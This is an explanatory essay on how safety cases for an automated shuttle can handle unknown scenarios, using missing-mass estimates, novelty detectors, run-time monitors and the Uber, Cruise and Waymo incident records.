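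A simulator's credibility depends on what the team wants to learn from it. Song and colleagues' interviewees thought that a simulator good enough for testing planning and control may be unsuitable for testing perception, because lighting, shadows and sensor effects are hard to reproduce. If the simulated hose is a grey cylinder whose position the software receives directly, the test can show that the shuttle stops once it has detected a hose. The team would need a track test to find out whether the camera detects a wet hose on wet asphalt.

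The software may also differ. One interviewee reported that a neural network can behave differently after engineers convert and optimise it for the vehicle's computer. A simulation that runs the original network may therefore behave slightly differently from the real shuttle.

The most direct check is to run the same concrete scenarios in the simulator and on the track and compare the results. Suppose the simulator correctly predicts the outcome of all 16 track tests. If the 16 had been a random sample of the 1,024, the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit of 17% on the share of wrong predictions, with 95% confidence. Up to about 170 of the simulated results could therefore still be wrong. The team would learn more by comparing measurements, such as the distance at which the detector first finds the person, instead of outcomes, because a simulator can correctly predict "stopped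 safely" while overestimating that distance by ten metres.

### When a list of scenarios becomes statistics

In automated driving, "scenario" has a second meaning, which can make statistical evidence look like scenario evidence. Many companies and research groups record traffic, sort it into scenarios and count how often each occurs. These measured frequencies supply the probabilities that are missing under scenario uncertainty, so a claim based on them is statistical.

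A single test process often uses both approaches. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a procedure in which engineers first choose combinations of parameter ranges to cover interactions, then draw exact values from those ranges, often according to their real-world distributions. Only the second step needs frequencies, and if the team takes its rain data from another town, the error will carry over to any failure rate it calculates from the drawn values.

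Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, tried to find out how much data a complete catalogue of scenarios needs. They used highD, a public set of drone recordings of German motorways. A neural network sorted three-second scenes with up to nine vehicles into categories by position and speed. The three versions they trained produced 64, 128 and 253 categories.

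They then treated the search for categories like collecting picture cards, some rarer than others. They added one imaginary category with a chosen frequency and ran simulations to estimate how many scenes it would take to see every category at least once, with 95% confidence.

| Frequency of the new category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
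| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The bottom row nearly matches the 299,573 that the zero-failure formula gives for a single event with a frequency of 1 in 100,000. At that frequency, the new category is so much rarer than the others that the number of categories hardly matters. The number of categories matters a great deal in the top row, because the finer catalogues contain known categories much rarer than 1 in 1,000. Finer categories separate situations that really differ, but they require more data, and Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable measure for choosing the right number.

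They call their figures approximations because they ran 100,000 simulations when their precision target required vastly more. They also balanced the data to make staying in lane, changing left and changing right about equally common, so the frequencies aren't those of real traffic. They had only about 14,000 scenes, far short of 300,000.

Even with 300,000 scenes, "complete" would overstate what had been shown. If scenes followed one another without a gap, a category that makes up 1 in 100,000 of them would occur about once every 83 hours of driving, or every eight or nine days for a shuttle that runs ten hours a day. The categories also include only vehicle positions and speeds, so a burning lorry and an ordinary broken-down one would fall into the same category.

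### "You can always assign a probability"

A Bayesian would object to the idea of scenario uncertainty, because Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, and anyone can have a degree of belief about fire hoses. Following Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, they also argue that people whose betting odds break the rules of probability can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. The team still has to act, and if it spends a day on the track with hoses rather than umbrellas, it behaves as if it had weighed one against the other. Cooke's complaint about appeals to deep uncertainty supports this objection.

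As an account of decisions, this is hard to fault. The difficulty comes when a safety case presents one person's number as a finding that outsiders should accept. Suppose the team is worried about people lying in the road at night. From talking to the police and the ambulance service, it is willing to say only that the shuttle will meet such a person between once in a million operating hours (10⁻⁶ per hour) and once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴ per hour). Suppose also that harm follows in 1% of these encounters. The risk is the product of the two, so it lies between

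10⁻⁶ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Burton and McDermid mention that bodies including the EU have named targets such as 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour. If the team applies that figure to this risk, its interval runs from a tenth of the target to ten times the target, so the evidence doesn't determine whether the shuttle passes.

A single number would hide this. If the team takes the middle of the range in orders of magnitude, 10⁻⁵ per hour, the risk equals the target. If it spreads its belief evenly over the orders of magnitude, the expected risk is about twice the target, and if it spreads its belief evenly over the rates themselves, five times. All three are reasonable ways to express ignorance. If harm followed in 0.3% of encounters, the two even spreads would fall on opposite sides of the target, so the team's choice between them would determine whether the expected risk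 met it.

The ends of the interval are also judgements, as a Bayesian could point out, and a team that is too sure of its upper end makes the same mistake as one that is too sure of its best guess. But two assessors can more easily agree that a rate is below 10⁻⁴ than that it is 2 × 10⁻⁵, and they can use the interval to check whether their remaining disagreement matters, as it does here.

The team can settle this in two ways. The first is to collect exposure data. If 1% of encounters cause harm, the shuttle meets the target as long as it encounters someone lying in the road no more than once in 100,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours of observation without a single such encounter, or 82 years for one shuttle running ten hours a day. Twenty ordinary buses with cameras, each running 15 hours a day on the same streets, would collect the same data in under three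 years, as long as enough of those hours are at night.

The alternative is a design that is safe even at the upper end of the interval. The team might fit a laser scanner that stops the shuttle for anything taller than ten centimetres, whether or not the software recognises it as a person.

| Encounters per hour | Risk if harm follows in 1% | Risk if harm follows in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
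| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |

If the scanner reduces harm to 0.1% of encounters, the shuttle meets the target across the whole exposure interval, so the team doesn't need a more precise exposure estimate. Supporting the 0.1% figure would take about 3,000 track runs without harm, using dummies in a realistic mix of clothing, positions and weather. Choosing that mix brings back some of the original problem, because the team has to estimate how often each condition occurs. If the design rules out harm altogether, for example by ending the service at dusk, the team needs neither the exposure rate nor the harm rate.

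Designing for the upper end also creates risks. A shuttle that brakes hard for every cardboard box will eventually throw a standing passenger to the floor. The team needs to know how often both situations occur to weigh that injury against the ones the scanner prevents. The calculation also covers only one situation on the list. If the target applies to all hazardous events together, a hundred situations that each just meet it could add up to a hundred times the permitted risk.

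## How can a safety case deal with what its models leave out?

Only a source outside a model can reveal what the model omits, and which source can help depends on whose knowledge is incomplete.

The easiest gap to close is one that only the running system has, as with the fire hoses, which are on the engineers' list but which the network doesn't recognise. The engineers can add hoses to the training images or fit a sensor that doesn't need to recognise them.

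The engineers' knowledge may have gaps too. Perhaps none of them knows about the children behind the bakery, although every bus driver on the route does. The team then needs to consult people with different experience, such as drivers, firefighters and engineers from another company, as well as accident files.

Sometimes nobody can know in advance what a model leaves out. Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, points out that e-scooters were not part of road traffic a decade earlier. Before people started riding them, no interview could have revealed how they would be ridden. For gaps like this, the team can only watch the street for changes and build a shuttle that stays safe when it encounters something unexpected.

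A measure that works for one of these gaps may not help with another. A software monitor outside the neural network can catch inputs that the network handles badly, but the same engineers usually design both, so the monitor may also miss situations that they did not anticipate.

### Four groups of measures

Gansch and Adee sort the measures against uncertainty into four groups, by analogy with an older classification of ways to deal with faults.

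| Group | What it does | A measure for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Avoids the uncertainty | Restrict the ODD to one street in daylight |
| Removal | Finds gaps and closes them | Have bus drivers review the hazard analysis |
| Tolerance | Keeps the system safe despite a gap | Add a laser scanner whose field of view overlaps the camera's |
| Forecasting | Estimates how much uncertainty remains | Count how often new kinds of event still turn up |

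They would start with prevention, because an uncertainty that the team has eliminated needs no further measures. Their position on tolerance is less clear. They argue that a system needs tolerance to cope with unforeseen scenarios, but also that tolerance can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because developers can build only limited knowledge into a system. They prefer to remove uncertainty during use, by observing the system in the field.

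Both statements can be true, because some kinds of tolerance need less knowledge than others. A scanner that stops the shuttle for any solid object doesn't need a list of objects. Its design still relies on the assumption that dangerous things stick up from the road, so it won't stop the shuttle for an open manhole.

### A state called "unknown"

Gansch and Adee illustrate removal with a Bayesian network for a camera that classifies objects. Its developers expect only cars and pedestrians, but they add a third state, "unknown", for anything else. The table gives the assumed frequency of each kind of object and the weights for what the camera reports.

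| Actual object | Frequency | Car | Pedestrian | Car or pedestrian | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Pedestrian | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Unknown | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The frequencies represent aleatory uncertainty. The "car or pedestrian" column represents the developers' epistemic uncertainty about how well the classifier performs, and is never an output of the camera. The "unknown" row represents ontological uncertainty.

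To find the weight for a report of "pedestrian", the developers multiply each entry in that column by the frequency of its row and add the results:

0.6 × 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.273

Evidence theory, another name for Dempster-Shafer theory, treats this as a lower limit. The undecided column contributes another 0.065, so the probability that the camera reports a pedestrian lies between 27.3% and 33.8%. (The "unknown" row adds up to only 0.9. If the missing weight belonged in the undecided column, the upper limit would be 34.8%.)

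The camera reports nothing in about 11% of encounters, and unknown objects account for nearly two thirds of these. This would suggest that the developers should study the surroundings more thoroughly and add new categories. If the undecided column were large, they would instead need more observations of cars and pedestrians. Gansch and Adee value the network because it helps distinguish these two cases.

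But the developers made up the frequency of 0.1. If they had entered 0.01 and kept the ratio of cars to pedestrians at two to one, unknown objects would account for only about 14% of the cases in which the camera reports nothing.

Adee accepts that such values are expert guesses. He argues that if an algorithm could quantify ontological uncertainty, the uncertainty would by definition become epistemic. His thesis extends the network to give a separate upper limit for each kind of uncertainty. In his example, the belief that a lidar detects a car is 0.40. Epistemic uncertainty raises the upper limit to 0.568, and uncertainty that mixes the epistemic and ontological kinds raises it to 0.60. The purely ontological limit stays at 0.40 whatever the experts enter, because weight assigned only to "unknown" supports neither "detected" nor "not detected".

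An "unknown" row is still a useful record of recognised ignorance, but a safety case shouldn't cite the number in it as evidence.

### Counting what turned up only once

A team that records what its shuttle meets can estimate how likely the shuttle is to meet something not yet in the record. Suppose observers sort every event on the route into types, such as "cyclist overtakes" or "dog off its lead". Some types will be missing because they haven't happened yet. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, a 2024 paper, explains that plain frequencies give these types a probability of zero. Statisticians call the true total probability of the unobserved types the *missing mass*.

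The *Good-Turing rule*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates it as

missing mass ≈ n₁ / N

Here *N* is the number of recorded events and *n₁* is the number of types that occurred exactly once. This works because an event whose type appears nowhere else in the record would have been new to someone who had seen only the other events. Exactly *n₁* of the *N* events are of this kind.

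Suppose the team records 20,000 events in 100 days and finds 50 types that occurred once. The estimated share of future events that will be of a type not yet on record is 50 / 20,000, or 0.25%. At 200 events a day, that is roughly one such event every two days.

The standard error of this estimate is approximately √(*n₁* + 2*n₂*) / *N*, where *n₂* is the number of types that occurred exactly twice. If 20 types occurred twice, the standard error is 0.047%, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.16% to 0.34%. A formula by the ecologist Anne Chao, *n₁*² / (2*n₂*), uses the same counts to give a rough minimum for the number of missing types, which here is about 62.

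*Besting Good–Turing* (2025) describes the rule as a standard tool that is most useful for rare items, and argues for another estimator that can do better. Software testers use the same idea. *STADS* (2018) treats program behaviours as species, and estimates the probability that the next generated test input will reveal a new one. That probability depends on how the inputs are generated. If the shuttle team applied the method to a simulator, it would learn when more simulation was unlikely to reveal new behaviours, but many might still appear on the street.

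### When is a type new?

The rule assumes that future events come from the same mix as the recorded ones. A record from April to July can't account for snow, and a new e-scooter hire scheme could suddenly make it out of date. The standard error also assumes that events are independent, but 30 of the 50 types might come from a single street festival.

The estimate also depends on someone recognizing new types as new. If the shuttle's own detector writes the record, it may give a strange object the nearest familiar label or miss it entirely. The number of types seen once would then stay low, making the estimate falsely reassuring. The team should have people review footage from cameras that record continuously, whether or not the detector reports anything.

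Nobody seems to have published a Good-Turing estimate for a driving record. Roßberg and colleagues came close, but they chose the frequency of their missing category instead of estimating it. Their categories would also be a poor basis for a Good-Turing estimate, because the neural network assigns every scene to the closest of a fixed number of categories, even if the scene fits none of them.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) makes a related distinction between coverage and completeness. A collection of scenarios can have high coverage of the driving data and still be incomplete if the scenarios leave out relevant details in those data. For example, a collection that describes every van as "parked van" may cover all the vans on the route but omit that one has its tail lift sticking out into the road.

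The result also depends on how finely the team divides its types. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) demonstrate this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable motion sensors. They first sorted the readings into 14 activities, then added sensor tilt and movement intensity, which produced 78 states. The share of data in states with too few examples rose. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability belonged to states with fewer than five examples. The same method gave a similar figure for 275 hospital admissions.

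Pal and colleagues present their measure as a Good-Turing framework, but they calculated these results from observed frequencies, which give a state that never occurred a probability of zero. The 95% therefore describes only how thinly the data cover states that did occur.

*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats the true distribution of operating conditions as unknown. It estimates that distribution using Bayesian methods with a range of priors, and gives the mismatch between the distribution and a set of test scenarios as an interval. An interval would be more honest than the supplier's "99.5% representative", but it would still cover only conditions that someone had defined.

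### Rare and deadly

The missing mass measures how often new types occur but doesn't account for how much harm they do. Most of them will probably be harmless. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a rare case isn't necessarily difficult for a network, even if the network never saw one during development. For example, a detector may well find a man carrying a cello across the road, even though this is an unusual sight.

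A deadly type of event could be so rare that it hardly affects the estimate. Suppose one event in ten million makes the shuttle accelerate towards a person. A record of 20,000 events has a 0.2% chance of containing such an event, and this type adds only 0.00001 percentage points to the missing mass, which is too little to notice in an estimate of 0.25%.

Assuming the worst doesn't help either. At 20 events an hour, a missing mass of 0.25% means 0.05 events of new types per hour. If all of them caused harm, the rate would be 500,000 times the target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour that Burton and McDermid mention. Even if the shuttle handled 999 out of 1,000 of them safely, the rate would still be 500 times the target.

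Pal and colleagues define a version that multiplies the probability of each poorly covered state by a weight for its consequences. This is sensible for states that somebody can name, but nobody can assign a weight to a type that nobody has thought of.

More data would help only slowly. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) shows that when the events that matter are very rare, perhaps one in a million, estimates from ordinary driving can vary so much that a reliable one requires an enormous sample. The team can use the Good-Turing estimate to compare parts of the route and to decide whether to keep looking, but not as an upper limit on the risk from the unknown.

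### Noticing the unfamiliar while driving

Forecasting happens before or between journeys. During a journey, the shuttle can run software that looks for signs that the current situation is unfamiliar.

*Out-of-distribution detection* scores how much each input differs from the training data. The simplest method uses the network's own output. A classifier usually converts its raw scores into shares that add up to one, such as 0.97 for "pedestrian" and 0.03 for everything else, and a low top share suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Other methods combine the raw scores into a single "energy" value, or measure how far an image lies from the known classes in the network's internal representation.

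In the simplest method, the shares must add up to one even if the object belongs to none of the classes, so such an object can still get a share of 0.97 for "pedestrian". Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) warn in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* that deep networks tend to be overconfident about unseen data.

An *ensemble* is a set of separately trained networks whose outputs can be compared. The outputs usually agree on familiar inputs, because the networks learned from plenty of similar examples, and are more likely to differ on unfamiliar ones. But networks trained on the same images can also produce the same wrong answer, as the correlated errors in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments showed.

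An independent monitor can use a different sensor or rule. On the shuttle, it could compare the camera's estimate of free space with a laser scanner's measurement, and slow the vehicle whenever the two conflict.

Detection helps only if the shuttle has enough time and a safe way to respond. Stopping is usually safe at walking pace on a quiet street, but not on a level crossing or in front of a fire station. Burton and McDermid identify a harder problem with systems that adapt themselves. Someone has to build a model that lets the supervising software recognise hazards that the supervised software does not represent.

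False alarms are also a problem. Suppose a detector flags 95% of new types and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 50 of the next 20,000 events are of new types, it will flag about 47 of those and nearly 1,000 familiar events. Fewer than one alarm in 20 would be justified, and the shuttle would stop needlessly ten times a day. Passengers would fall, drivers behind would start to overtake, and someone would eventually raise the alarm threshold. The team could have the shuttle slow down at a weak alarm and stop only at a strong one, but it would have to show that slowing down is enough.

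### Testing a detector on novelties

A team would normally get the 95% in that example by testing the detector on 1,000 pictures of things missing from the training data, such as hoses, kangaroos and fallen trees, and finding that it flagged 950. If these pictures were a random sample of the novelties the shuttle will meet, a 95% interval for the detection rate would run from about 93.5% to 96.3%.

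The test images aren't a random sample, because the team chose them, and they show only things that somebody thought of and could photograph. Pal and colleagues note that many benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection also use hand-picked outliers, which don't represent valid but rare situations within the system's normal domain. A pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge differs far less obviously from an ordinary street scene than a kangaroo does, and the detector may score that image as normal.

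A detector that checks whether an input looks familiar doesn't check the assumptions of the software that uses its results. In Volvo's case, after engineers had added enough pictures of kangaroos to the training data, a detector might have treated a kangaroo in mid-hop as familiar, even though the software wrongly assumed that its feet were on the ground.

The team can get better evidence by freezing the detector and continuing to record the street. Each time reviewers find a type new to the record, they check whether the detector flagged it on its first appearance. If it flagged all of the first 60, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share it misses, with 95% confidence. These types are a fairer test than the team's own pictures because they came from the street. But they are the more common new types, since they appeared within months, and they include only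 those the reviewers noticed. The result therefore provides little evidence about a type that occurs once in ten million events.

### A monitor in a world of 100 squares

Eilers and colleagues, including Burton, tested a monitor they describe as a measure against ontological uncertainty. They trained agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Over a million training steps, each agent learned to reach a goal on a ten-by-ten grid with ten obstacles. The researchers then added an obstacle of a kind the agents had never encountered.

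The monitor compares the moves proposed by an ensemble of agents. It reports low uncertainty when nearly all the agents choose the same move and high uncertainty when their choices are spread evenly. This causes false alarms wherever two routes are equally good. For example, when the goal is diagonally away, some agents move sideways and others move up or down, though neither move is dangerous.

To correct for this, the researchers replaced the unknown obstacle with a familiar one, measured the disagreement again and subtracted the result from the first measurement. The difference was the disagreement due to the obstacle's unfamiliarity.

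| Monitor | Average probability of a missed hazard | Average probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16% | 0% |
| Ensemble only | 0.39% | 11.5% |
| Ensemble with correction | 0.25% | 11.2% |

The corrected monitor reduced missed hazards by a factor of about 17 compared with no monitor, and about 1.6 compared with the ensemble alone. The paper's text gives 20 and 1.75, which don't match its table. The calculation assumes that an agent always avoids the obstacle after an alarm.

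These results are encouraging for a first experiment, but the correction involves replacing the unknown obstacle, and the researchers knew which one to replace only because they had put it there. On a street, identifying the unfamiliar object is a large part of the problem. Eilers and colleagues leave to future work finding a suitable familiar comparison, dealing with the high rate of false alarms and testing in more realistic settings. The experiment shows that disagreement in an ensemble can reveal an unfamiliar object in a very simple world, but it can't provide a detection rate for the shuttle's safety case.

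### Searching for omissions

Run-time monitors concern the system's gaps. To find their own, engineers can look for failures that their model doesn't explain.

Adee looked for conditions missing from a model of how lidar sensors detect vehicles. Experts first drew a network of the causes they expected to affect detection, including occlusion, reflections and weather, and Adee estimated the strength of each effect from labelled data. Statistical tests then picked out scenes that the model explained poorly, and people examined them. Some contained cars loaded on a trailer, and others had labelling errors. As a result of the search, Adee added traffic density to the network as a new triggering condition and estimated its effect.

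*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes this kind of search and cautions that a scene may look unusual by chance. If a team tests 1,000 ordinary scenes at the 5% level, about 50 will look unusual, so the team should check any new condition on fresh data.

According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the methods in ISO 21448 also include varying scenario parameters systematically or at random. This search can reveal an unexpected dangerous combination of rain, speed and hose thickness, but it can't identify a parameter that was left out.

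The team can also have two groups search separately, then use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many hazardous situations both missed. Suppose one group finds 40 situations and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second group found half of the first group's situations. If it also found half of all situations, the total is 60. Together the groups found 50, so about ten are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many they catch again.

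This works only if the groups search independently and each situation is equally easy to find. Two groups of engineers from the same company will tend to find the same obvious situations and overlook the same obscure ones. The overlap will then be too large and the estimate too low. A group of bus drivers and a group of engineers would be better, though neither would think of a vehicle that doesn't exist yet.

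### Can any evidence bear on the unknown?

A sceptical assessor could object that all these methods produce evidence only about things the team has already met or imagined. Once the team finds an omission, it is no longer unknown, and by definition the team has no evidence about the omissions that remain.

The objection is correct that no search can show nothing hazardous is missing from the model, and a safety case that claims this should fail its review. Burton and McDermid also doubt the weaker claim that unknown triggering conditions are acceptably rare. They expect any argument for that claim to carry considerable assurance uncertainty, and more as systems become more complex.

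But some facts about the shuttle, such as its exposure to new types of event, limit the harm from an omission, whatever the omission is. Suppose that 30 of the 50 types seen once came from the stretch of road outside the station, which accounts for 4,000 of the 20,000 events. Avoiding that stretch would remove a fifth of the events and halve the estimated missing mass, the share of events whose type is new, from 0.25% to 20 / 16,000, or 0.125%. The team should confirm this with a fresh record, since it picked the stretch after seeing the numbers. It must also show that the shuttle stays within the restricted domain.

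Another is its spare capacity. Slowing from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour cuts the shuttle's stopping distance by about two thirds, as in the example of the parked van, and leaves it with a quarter of the kinetic energy if it doesn't brake at all. The team can establish both facts on a test track without knowing what will enter the road. Burton and McDermid's principle of resilience needs this sort of evidence. It covers a large class of surprises without the team having to list them, though a slow shuttle can still shut its doors on someone's arm.

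The team can also document who searched for omissions, what they found and how quickly new discoveries are declining, to show that the search works. A search that has found nothing for a year is good evidence only if it could have found something. To test this, the team might remove some known situations from the list and check whether a new group rediscovers them, although this check has the same weakness as testing a detector on hand-picked novelties.

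The safety case can then make claims that an assessor can check. For example, it might state that reviewers found 12 new types of event in the latest 10,000, that the shuttle kept a safe distance in all 12, and that the shuttle never exceeds 10 kilometres an hour where people cross. It should record the possibility of a harmful type not yet seen as an open defeater, and explain why the team considers the remaining risk tolerable.

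## What happens to the safety case when the system meets something new in service?

Suppose that in its fifth month of service, the shuttle meets two people carrying a large mirror across the road. The camera picks up a reflection of empty street, the laser beam bounces off the mirror at an angle, and the shuttle brakes only when it detects the carriers' feet.

Mirrors were an ontological uncertainty for the team until that morning, but by the afternoon they are a scenario it can test by varying a mirror's angle on the track. The team still doesn't know how often people carry mirrors across the route, so it starts reviewing street footage. If it finds one more mirror in the next 300 days of footage, the 95% interval for the frequency runs from one every 54 days to one every 12,000. Nine mirrors in 2,700 days of footage from similar routes would narrow the interval to between one every 158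 days and one every 656, which is precise enough to use in a calculation.

The first mirror doesn't belong in the count, because the team only started counting when it appeared. Many equally rare events haven't happened yet, and nobody is counting those. Including the event that drew attention makes its type look more common than it is.

An event can also move back from statistical to scenario uncertainty. If a furniture shop opens beside the route, the measured frequency of mirrors is out of date. If the team retrains the detector, the test track results apply to software that the shuttle no longer runs.

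A system's surroundings can change within minutes. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars when a power failure put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025. One dark traffic light is an easy scenario to list and test, but a test with one car at one junction would not reveal how robotaxis get in each other's way when a blackout affects many of them at many junctions at once.

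Official records of three incidents show such changes in more detail. The investigators did not use Burton and McDermid's categories, so the classifications below are interpretations of their findings.

### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

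Uber's software modelled pedestrians, and if it consistently classified someone as one, it could predict from their movement that they would cross between junctions. But it never assigned crossing there as a pedestrian's goal, and it discarded an object's past positions whenever the object's class changed. The woman's class switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". After each switch, the software treated her as a new object and usually predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane.

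Even 2.6 seconds before impact, braking at less than 5 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in time. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but it did not detect the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, when that was no longer enough. By design, it then suppressed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

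The company knew about the scenario of people crossing between junctions, because it trained its operators to expect them. The omission was ontological for the software that predicted the pedestrian's path, because the software had no way to represent a person whose classification kept changing while she walked steadily across the road. The engineers may also have missed how the changes in classification would combine with the discarded tracking history.

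Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to include crossing between junctions as a possible goal. It also removed the one-second delay and reactivated Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which had been switched off during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, this braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

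The city also changed the road, replacing a brick path on the median with rocks and making the no-crossing signs visible from both sides. Any earlier count of people crossing there would have become unreliable.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven vehicle struck a woman in San Francisco (Reuters, *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, 2024). A driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, then hit her, pulled forward and dragged her about six metres.

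Cruise had evidently modelled collisions, because the car could respond to one with an emergency stop. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found three errors that led the car to drive on instead. The software failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and was wrong about the car's own position.

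A collision with a pedestrian was therefore a scenario, but the list of scenarios also has to cover the seconds after impact. The software had no correct representation of the woman's position under the car and no sign that one was missing, so her position was an ontological uncertainty for the software. It is harder to judge whether it was also one for the engineers.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after such a collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and GM shut down the robotaxi service. Koopman (2024) reports that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and that the company cut 24% of its workforce.

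### School buses, 2025 and 2026

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo had modelled this, and had also given its cars a feature to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, traces the problem to a software release of 20 August 2025. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while children could still be crossing.

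The feature had not caused this behaviour before, so the update created an interaction that nobody had listed. This introduced an ontological uncertainty into a scenario that had already been tested, stopping for a school bus. Waymo found the first known case through field monitoring on 22 September. By 17 November, it had updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritise staying stopped for the bus.

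The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports this sequence as a preliminary finding. This violation looked like the earlier ones from the street, but here the software had relied on a person's wrong answer.

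Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the regulator's filing as saying that "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified came after the fix. The article also reports Waymo's statement that its cars have had no citations since March.

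That majority shows that the fix did not remove every cause, but it does not show that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. If 40% of the incidents fell in those nine weeks and 60% in 36 school weeks afterwards, the weekly rate would have dropped by more than 60%.

Waymo could not have established this from service data before it released the fix. It knows of 12 citations linked to the fault, or about 1.4 a week from mid-September to mid-November. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen tenfold, it would have needed about 21 school weeks without a citation. It began installing the fix six days after deciding to, so it must have based the decision on other evidence.

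### Monitoring at three layers

Burton and McDermid propose three monitoring loops. In each, someone observes the system and its surroundings, compares the observations with the safety case's predictions, and changes something if they differ.

| Layer | What people or software observe | Possible response for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Technical and human factors | Signs of danger during the journey | The monitoring software slows the shuttle, or a supervisor stops it |
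| Management and operations | Changes in the street, human interventions, the state of the system and whether the safety case is still valid | The operator orders new tests, changes the software or restricts the ODD |
| Regulation and governance | Differences between predicted and actual risk, and the causes of accidents and near misses | The regulator demands improvements or changes the rules |

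The technical loop protects the current journey, while the operational loop is used to find mistakes in the safety argument that allowed it. Burton and McDermid suggest that a regulator can also learn from which manufacturers' vehicles have a problem. If only one manufacturer is affected, the regulator might work with that company to reduce assurance uncertainty. If all of them are, the specification or the rules may be at fault.

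In Tempe, all three loops had gaps. The technical loop consisted largely of one inattentive operator and software that suppressed braking. In the operational loop, Uber's operators reported that people occasionally crossed the road between junctions. Supervisors had video of the operators but rarely reviewed it. Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests.

Waymo's operational loop worked better, since it found the first case and led to a correction within two months. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency started its own investigation on 17 October because of media reports. The agency had one video of such an event, and School Transportation News quotes its reasoning that, with about two million miles of driving a week, earlier incidents of the same kind were likely.

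What regulators can learn from incidents in service also depends on what companies disclose. Cruise acknowledges that California suspended its permits partly because, according to the regulator, the company failed to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian when they met the morning after the crash.

### Early signs that an assumption is false

A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim or assumption in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the team has to re-examine the claim, even if nobody has been harmed. Burton and McDermid's "operational risk indicators" serve much the same purpose.

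| Assumption about the shuttle | Indicator |
|---|---|
| At most 10% of encounters with pedestrians happen at night | The weekly share of encounters at night |
| The camera judges distance to within 10% | The share of objects for which camera and laser scanner differ by more |
| The detector's classifications are stable | The share of tracked objects that change class |
| Remote assistants answer correctly | The share of answers that a second reviewer overturns |

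Suppose the shuttle has 2,000 encounters a week, so about 200 should happen at night. The team sets the threshold at 240. If the true share rises to 13%, the indicator has about a 90% chance of exceeding the threshold in any week. With the miss rates used earlier for day and night, the expected number of missed pedestrians would rise only from 0.22 to 0.28 a week. The team would need more than ten years of counting misses to notice that increase.

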